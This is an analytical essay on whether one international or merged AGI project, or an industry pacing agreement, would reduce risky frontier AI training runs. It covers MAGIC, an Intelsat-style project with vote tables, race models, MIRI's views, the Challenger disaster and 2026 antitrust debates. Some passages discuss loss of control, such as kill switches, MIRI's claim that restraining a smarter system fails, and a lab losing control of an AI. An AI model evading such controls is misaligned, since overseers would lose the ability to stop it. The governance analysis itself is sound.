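Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the strictest of the AI proposals in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above a compute threshold everywhere else. They would order cloud companies to block such runs, check each other's enforcement, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. Developers of narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue their work.

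The suggested threshold was 10^24 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 45 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, so the same threshold would now stop many developers who are well behind the frontier.

MAGIC's researchers would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs they could prove safe. They would try something slightly more capable only after finding one. If they couldn't prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. In terms of Scher's urn, the project would draw balls rarely and inspect each one first. *Taking control* (2023), a wider plan that includes MAGIC, would add a global cap on computing power so that the project had no rivals to race.

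The project's research could itself be dangerous, because a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller model could also be used to make the largest models far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that the project vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries. They concede that a greater variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

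The MAGIC paper acknowledges that it does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. It suggests that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them. The paper also has no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide that a design was safe enough to develop further. Researchers may never find the proof that MAGIC requires. MAGIC would then amount to a moratorium plus a laboratory, which is close to what MIRI wants from a treaty.

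### The history of Intelsat

MacAskill instead starts by asking what the United States might accept. His model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

According to Forethought's history of the organisation, President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in 1961 because the country was behind in the space race and he wanted a quick victory. His officials also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a company, COMSAT, to work with other nations. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

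Votes depended on telephone traffic. The United States had 60.1% at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points from other members on top of the US vote, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

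Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, reached global coverage in 1969, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The United States had secured favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems.

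Intelsat then faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones, such as Eutelsat and ArabSat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic. Rich countries lost interest in supporting a shared system, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive for doing so. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Competition lowered prices for satellite customers. If an AGI project also lost its monopoly, each new competitor would be another frontier developer making critical attempts. A monopoly of ten or fifteen years could still be very valuable if the project used the time to learn how to build AI safely, but it would only delay the other attempts.

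Intelsat also had an easier start. The US government controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite, so AT&T could not have gone ahead without the government's cooperation. Today's AI companies own their chips and have already trained frontier models.

### How Intelsat for AGI would work

In the plan Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill divides the founding members into two groups. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip industry, to make China more likely to join later.

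The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had verifiably stayed within the training limits and had not attacked members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside it, and would have to let the project check that they were not giving the model the ability to automate AI research. This is looser than MAGIC, because a company might get permission to train a very large model for some other purpose. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a note in favour of restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting.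 Its author is unsure whether developers could separate the two.

Countries in good standing could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. They would also get a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would be cut off from AI-related trade.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. If it hired three and let each train its own models, there would still be three developers under one owner.

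Two technical measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over once AGI exists. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. "If technically feasible", MacAskill adds, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine to agree. A computer has to use the weights whenever the model runs, so the protection would have to withstand an attempt to extract them by the government that controlled the building.

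He does not specify whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one could, any founder could stop a critical attempt, but could also threaten a shutdown to get its way in an unrelated dispute.

### A vote on releasing a model

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty does not.

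Suppose the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of their 15%, countries have bought all the equity for sale, and countries in good standing can vote. The results would be:

| Who votes for release | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Under the summary | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The US and all eight other founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Released | Released |
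| The US and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 of 9 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The US, three other founders and every other country | 90.6% | 4 of 9 | Blocked | Released |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 of 9 | Blocked | Blocked |

The other countries could therefore stop the United States from releasing a model, but could not release one against its wishes. If only one founder objected, the United States could still win the vote under the draft treaty by gaining about 1.5 more percentage points from countries outside the founding group.

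The founders' rule matters more if companies buy the equity. If they bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, just over two-thirds. Under the draft treaty, it could then release a model on its own.

A larger gap is that the treaty's list of major decisions covers deploying models and releasing their weights, but not starting a larger training run or using a new model inside the project. Either of those last two steps could be a critical attempt, and under the default rule the United States could approve it with its own 52% of the votes. Other members would have to set limits in advance, through the project's policy on which safety measures each level of capability requires. That policy would need two-thirds of the votes.

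### The meanings of "CERN for AI"

Many people who want international AI development call their proposal a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. They fall into roughly four groups, which would have different effects on the number of attempts.

| What "CERN for AI" means | Effect on the number of critical attempts |
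|---|---|
| A public alternative to the commercial companies | Could rise, if the new laboratory reached the frontier |
| An international institute that tests models | Little change, unless it could block a model |
| A way to make Europe competitive in AI computing | Could rise, for the same reason |
| A joint project to build frontier models | Could fall, if existing developers joined or stopped |

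In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage suggests the fourth kind, merging frontier AI efforts into one secure, safe and transparent project. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described a similar facility that would do the world's frontier training, alongside an agency that would let countries build up large amounts of computing power only if they accepted verifiable safety rules.

The European proposals have more political support, but they would combine only European efforts. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* takes up European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's call for a new institution to build trustworthy AI. Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, at the same think tank, want the EU to pool its resources in a single effort to develop world-class models. American and Chinese companies would continue their own work, so a successful European project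 would add one more frontier developer. It might still reduce risk by discovering safer methods that others adopted, but that is a separate argument from the one for consolidation.

Chatham House asks whether CERN's model of depoliticised cooperation could work for AI governance. Cooperation at CERN was easier because it studied basic physics, which offered its members little immediate profit or military gain. CERN also never needed a ban on competitors, since few countries could afford or would want a second giant collider. A frontier AI model costs far less and earns money, so a CERN for AI would need the power to stop others from building their own.

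### Alternatives with several projects

In 2025 Bostrom proposed a model called open global investment, in which one or more private companies would develop AGI. Governments would regulate the companies, strengthen their internal governance and protect investors from having their shares seized. People and countries around the world could buy shares, so more of them would benefit if AGI made the companies very valuable. He argued that this was more practical than a new international organisation, especially if AGI was only a few years away.

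This might make development less competitive, because an investor with shares in several companies gains little when one beats another. But it would not limit the number of companies or their attempts. Any reduction would have to come from the accompanying regulation, or from shareholders willing to vote for delay.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for a coalition of governments overseeing several secure laboratories, partly to avoid a single point of failure and a single holder of power. If one laboratory lost control of an AI, the others might be able to help contain it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite his writing and consider a version of MAGIC with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. They add that having several laboratories would make security and control harder.

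The value of such a coalition depends on whether it coordinates attempts as well as research. If five laboratories each made an attempt, the total risk would be the same as for five companies, 22.6% in the earlier example. If the coalition let only one laboratory make the next attempt while the other four studied the results, the immediate risk would be 5%. That would require an authority able to tell the other four to wait.

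### Would governments agree?

The United States might not want to share a technology in which it leads. MacAskill gives several reasons for it to share: other countries would help pay, their researchers would be more willing to take part, and the project could secure the supply of chips. He also lists threats that allies could make. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make advanced chips, and the Netherlands could withhold them.

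He accepts that many of these demands look very unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it. He may be right about the smaller countries. But the same belief would make the United States more tempted to go alone, just as confidence in a long atomic monopoly made some American officials reluctant to share control in 1946.

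China is an even harder case. MacAskill would invite it to join, but only as a non-founding member, because he presumes the United States would reject it as a founder. Even if China bought the whole 23% on sale and received its part of the good-standing share, it would not have the one-third it needed to block a release alone. A Soviet adviser raised a similar objection in 1946, when he predicted that the international atomic authority would probably be American in practice. China would also have to prove that it was not training large models, which would raise the same inspection problem that divided the superpowers then.

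A UN-led project might look fairer to China, but MacAskill fears deadlock in the Security Council. He admits that the founding group he proposes is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries any real say.

Time is another obstacle. Intelsat took two years to go from an act of Congress to a signed agreement, even though it involved only a small group of allies and the United States was willing. Another proposal in Forethought's series is meant to speed up negotiations. Once AI reached an agreed level of capability, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time for such negotiations unless governments have prepared most of the text beforehand.

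Some people who want international control would therefore aim for less than a monopoly. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible. In 1957, after the Baruch Plan failed, countries created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. An AI equivalent could inspect rival companies and enforce limits on what they built without merging them into one organisation. It could prevent critical attempts if the limits were below the danger point and governments enforced them.

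MacAskill thinks it is still worth working out the details of a single project, in case some event suddenly changes what politicians will accept. Forethought describes the series as work in progress that it doesn't plan to continue. The atomic case gives some reason to prepare early, since Zaidi and Dafoe found that an extreme-sounding plan became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. They also found that much of the support for the plan was shallow, and by mid-1946 the US administration had given up any hope it had of international control.

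## Would one project take more care over each attempt than several rivals?

A single project, national or international, would make fewer attempts, but it would not reduce the danger if it were so reckless that those attempts carried more risk in total. People who favour a single project usually expect it to be more careful than several rivals, because it would have more time.

A company that has just trained a new model can spend three more months testing it, but a rival may release something comparable in the meantime and take its customers. The company bears the whole loss from waiting, while most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people. It would lose more from a pause, because nobody knows how long a pause will last and rivals keep training throughout. Anthropic's safety policy allowed for this pressure by including an exception for when rivals were less careful.

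### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up in order to build the first powerful AI. They assumed the following:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
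4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals.

In this model, only one team ever builds an AI, so adding teams can only make that attempt less careful, not increase the number of attempts.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

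*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. The average lead shrinks as teams are added, from a third of the range of capabilities with two teams to a sixth with five.

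The table applies the formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the whole gap between the least and most capable teams when *μ* is 1, but only a quarter of it when *μ* is 4.

| Whose capabilities each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 4, two teams | *μ* = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
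| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean a higher chance of disaster, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also linked falling behind to carelessness. AI companies publish benchmark scores, so the bottom row is probably closest to today's industry.

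With only one team, nobody can overtake it, so it has no reason to give up any safety and the risk is zero. This result depends on assuming that total safety is possible and that fear of losing is the only reason to cut corners.

### How much time a race might cost

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast companies develop AI rather than how many precautions they take. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%.

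Going slower helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's example, each year of research cuts the danger from every later system by about 64%. The companies race anyway, because arriving first may win them the market and because each considers only its own share of the danger it adds. Each company also races harder as the number of companies grows.

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. His model therefore can't show that real companies would race this fast, but it does show that if they did, a speed limit covering all of them could reduce the risk far more than ordinary safety spending. In the model, requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing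 power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%.

A single owner of all three companies could impose the slower pace, but so could a regulator, without a merger.

### Competing to be safe

Forethought's researchers point out that competition can also make companies more careful. Rivals have a reason to look for flaws in each other's systems. They may publish safety research to look more responsible, and may build safer products if customers want and can recognise them. A single project would lose these incentives, and its internal teams might still race each other.

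*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race with this kind of scrutiny. Two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and in each round they either follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster. Outsiders may discover that a team has skipped them, in which case customers reject its product and it earns nothing. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, it gets two-thirds of the market against a careful rival, instead of half, if it isn't caught. If precautions take time but no money, such a team would earn more on average by following them once the chance of discovery exceeds one in four.

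This works only if customers punish a company that is caught, which Scher came to doubt after the release of o3.

Companies also have reasons to withhold safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that communications staff may resist publishing work that could frighten the public or help a competitor. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. The employee said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it suggests that competition encourages companies to publish safety research mainly when it makes them look good. A single project would have no competitors to help, but it could still hide embarrassing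 results, and fewer outside experts would be able to find them.

Forethought's researchers think it fairly feasible to regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies, though they admit that good regulation is hard in such a new field. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which argues for international inspection instead of a joint project, notes that the EU passed its AI Act before defining every technical threshold, and that governments agreed a general convention on the ozone layer before negotiating detailed limits in the Montreal Protocol. A law could likewise give a regulator power over the pace of AI development before anyone had settled the exact limits.

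In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the latest American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan argues that the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but that each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

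### Would a merger lengthen the American lead?

Merging the American companies would end the race between them, but not the race with China. Forethought's researchers see an argument that a merger would make that race less intense too. Pooling the companies' computing power would speed up American development and could lengthen the country's lead over China. With a long enough lead, the United States could pause for some months between building human-level AI and building superintelligence, when safety work may be most valuable.

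They also give several reasons why the lead might not grow. China could merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy or a lack of new ideas might slow the American project, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which the project would depend on for chips. If pooling computing power added five months to a seven-month lead, but bureaucracy took away two and a Chinese merger took away four, the lead would shrink to six months.

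The government would also have to be willing to use its lead to pause. A president who had merged the industry to beat China would find it hard to justify stopping. If a merger lengthened the lead from seven months to twelve but lowered the chance of pausing for the whole lead from 50% to 25%, the expected pause would shrink from 3.5 months to 3.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for China and the United States to cooperate on safety research.

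The formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* show how much hostility could matter. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1, meaning that each considered the other's success as bad as a disaster. If capabilities were public, the risk would fall only from 27% to 23% when *μ* is 4, and would stay at about 67% when *μ* is 1.

Forethought's researchers admit that China might speed up less than they expect, perhaps because it lacks the chips, but limited computing power has not stopped Chinese developers from staying fairly close so far. In Gan's example, going from 18 months to 69 adds a delay of 51 months, which is much longer than any lead the United States is likely to have. The United States could therefore safely go that slowly only if China did too.

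### MIRI's objection to a careful project

Suppose China did join, and governments banned all frontier AI development outside a single project under tight international controls. MIRI (2025) wrote of this arrangement: "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die."

MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* gives its general reasons for pessimism, which would apply to a single project as much as to competing companies:

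- Today's most important methods of steering AI won't work on superhuman systems, which MIRI says OpenAI itself admits.
- Attempts to restrain or deceive a more intelligent system are likely to fail, including in ways nobody can foresee.
- Using weaker AIs to align a superintelligence is unsound.
- Even a well-funded crash programme could not reliably tell which proposed solutions were adequate.

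A single project could hire the best researchers and give them more time, but they might still choose a wrong solution that passed every test they could safely run. In its *Briefing on Extinction Risk* (2024), MIRI rejects the idea that it is enough for the "right" people to build superintelligence before the "wrong" ones do, and concludes that superintelligence will probably have to wait a long time.

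If MIRI is right, greater care could reduce the risk without making an attempt acceptable. Lowering the risk from 95% to 90% would double the chance of survival, but banning the attempt would still be much safer.

A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's argument, makes the good objection that the post implicitly assumes a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman, leaving researchers almost no time to study the systems in between. If a project had two years with roughly human-level AI, it might learn a lot from those systems and use them for safety research. The commenter doesn't claim that two years would be enough, but says MIRI's argument skips important steps unless it explains why they wouldn't be.

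In Gan's model, delay reduces the danger because safety research keeps producing useful knowledge. If the research produced none, going slower would only mean spending longer with dangerous systems. MIRI's reasons make failure a serious possibility, but they don't establish that it is by far the most likely outcome if takeoff is slow.

MIRI (2026) again predicted catastrophe if anyone built superhuman AI "using present methods". That prediction would not apply to a single project that waited for better methods, perhaps for decades, but the project would have to resist pressure from the governments funding it.

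### What happened at NASA

NASA had no domestic competitor in human spaceflight when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the rockets' joints fail, and they recommended delaying the launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

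The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, called the decision to launch flawed and criticised the pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA had promised frequent flights and was trying to reach 24 a year, although it had managed only nine in 1985. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, so managers came to treat the damage as acceptable.

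Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers were much closer. After the second loss, Columbia in 2003, investigators again found schedule pressure, this time to finish part of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers who had grown used to a known fault.

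NASA had some competition, because the shuttle and Europe's Ariane rocket both launched commercial satellites. Rivalry can also cause similar failures. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX because Airbus had a new competing aircraft, and a congressional investigation linked that pressure to the failures behind two crashes that killed 346 people. These cases can't show whether monopolies or rivals are more careful on average, but Challenger shows that organizations can cut corners for reasons other than fear of losing to a rival. A single AI project could still face deadlines set by a president's term in office or by promises to the legislature that funds it.

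The pause rules in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would let worried staff halt work briefly, a power Thiokol's engineers did not have over the launch. But senior people would decide on any longer halt, and they would be under the most pressure to meet the deadline.

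## Can rival companies cut the number of attempts by agreement, without merging?

Rival companies could stay separate and agree to make fewer attempts. No single organisation would then have all the most capable models, and no government would have to buy or merge companies. But each company would have to trust competitors whose work it can't see.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Under the clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter, OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

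If OpenAI kept this promise, there would be one fewer frontier developer. In the earlier example of five developers with a 5% risk each, the total risk would fall from 22.6% to 18.5%, as long as OpenAI's help did not lead the other project to make extra attempts.

OpenAI does not appear to have ever applied the clause, which is unsurprising given its conditions. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, was careful enough and was likely to succeed. The rival would also have to be ahead, and the leading American companies are usually so close together that OpenAI could reasonably believe it would succeed first.

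OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one of the ways the company had kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. But the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 dropped the promise, according to Euronews (2026), although the charter was still on its website in June. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was "for no one to have the ring". That view is hard to reconcile with a promise to help one project finish first.

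### What the companies proposed in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their main request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wanted these tools to exist in case the world needed them, as MIRI does with its Off Switch, but nobody promised to slow down.

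In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown. He worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could cause a catastrophe. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment on the weak models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

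He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the plan within hours.

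Musk's version was much weaker. He first wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release would not prevent a critical attempt inside the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the plan. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

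The White House Accord followed on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers: controls on each model during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

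At the end of November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

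| Proposal | Promise | Who checks | Effect on critical attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Help a careful rival that is close to AGI | Only OpenAI | One developer fewer, if ever applied |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None; it requests tools for slowing down | Nobody | None directly |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Evaluators now, limits on speed later | The evaluators | Slower, not necessarily fewer |
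| White House Accord, September 2026 | Controls and audits | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | More supervision |
| Anthropic's own delays, November 2026 | Six weeks before pre-training, 14 days before research use | Mainly Anthropic | Later, not necessarily fewer |

None of the 2026 proposals sets a maximum number of attempts, and Amodei would probably not want one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on developers' choices, so he focuses on making each attempt safer. Scher would have developers make fewer attempts as well as safer ones.

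### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In a typical cartel, companies agree to produce less so they can charge more. An agreement to delay better AI models could look similar, because customers would wait longer and no company would fear losing them to a faster rival. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that enforcers could treat such a pact as a restriction of output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

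Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its motive. He thinks the companies should have proposed common safety protocols and presented any delay as a by-product. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output. He thinks the law would protect such agreements as "ancillary restraints", restrictions that legitimate cooperation needs in order to work.

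AI companies that agreed on minimum safety precautions would have to leave each other free to exceed them, or the agreement could break competition law. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they cooperated on technology to clean exhaust fumes and then agreed not to do better than emissions law required.

Amodei made the clearest public request for an exemption in his essay, asking the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety and had been talking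 about it for several weeks.

Officials mostly gave the same answer as Lehane. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their responses. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left room for safety cooperation and offered to meet with any company that had a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption.

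These answers cover only the easier part of the request. Woodward alluded to a 2014 government statement that companies may share technical information about cyber threats. Agreeing with a competitor to delay a training run is very different from telling it about a security flaw, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says whether it would currently expect to challenge a planned agreement. The department is also reportedly considering new guidance.

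Ferguson has some reason to be suspicious. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A pact that held every company to the same pace would help the leader stay ahead. A law that set the pace would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of bargaining with each other. However, Trump has rejected a slowdown.

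### Why companies might break their promises

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it.

Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion. If one keeps training while the other pauses, it takes $80 billion. Each company that keeps training also adds a risk of disaster that costs both companies $10 billion on average. One company's expected earnings are then:

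| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Company keeps training | $70 billion | $30 billion |

Each company earns $20 billion more by training, whether or not its rival trains. Both therefore train, and each ends up with $30 billion instead of the $50 billion it would have if neither trained. A guaranteed penalty of more than $20 billion would change their decision, but the White House Accord has no penalties.

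Fear of retaliation can sometimes replace a penalty. If the same situation comes up repeatedly, each company might keep its promise because, if it cheated, its rival would never pause again. Cheating would then bring an extra $20 billion once and cost $20 billion in every later round. With these numbers, keeping the promise is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance after each round that another will follow. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the cheating, the chance has to be at least 71%.

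Such an agreement would probably be weakest just before AGI. A company that expects the first developer of AGI to win the market permanently has little to fear from breaking the agreement, because it expects no later competition in which rivals could retaliate.

Companies that never signed are another problem. If one of them keeps training, a signatory would earn more by training too, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Of the nine leading developers in Epoch's scores, the five American ones signed the White House Accord and the four Chinese ones did not. New companies could also hire researchers impatient with the pause.

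Scientists have sometimes restrained their own research. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep research on new DNA technologies from moving faster than safety work. It adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back, and AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists did.

### What evaluators inside the companies could add

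A company can see when a rival releases a model, but it usually can't see when the rival started training it. Evaluators working inside the rival could see that. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff, and for this role he suggests organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

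If one team of evaluators worked in every company, it could confirm that all of them were keeping to a limit without revealing any company's plans to the others. In the example above, detecting cheating after one round instead of two would lower the required chance of another round from 71% to 50%. Evaluators could also report a model that a company was using only internally.

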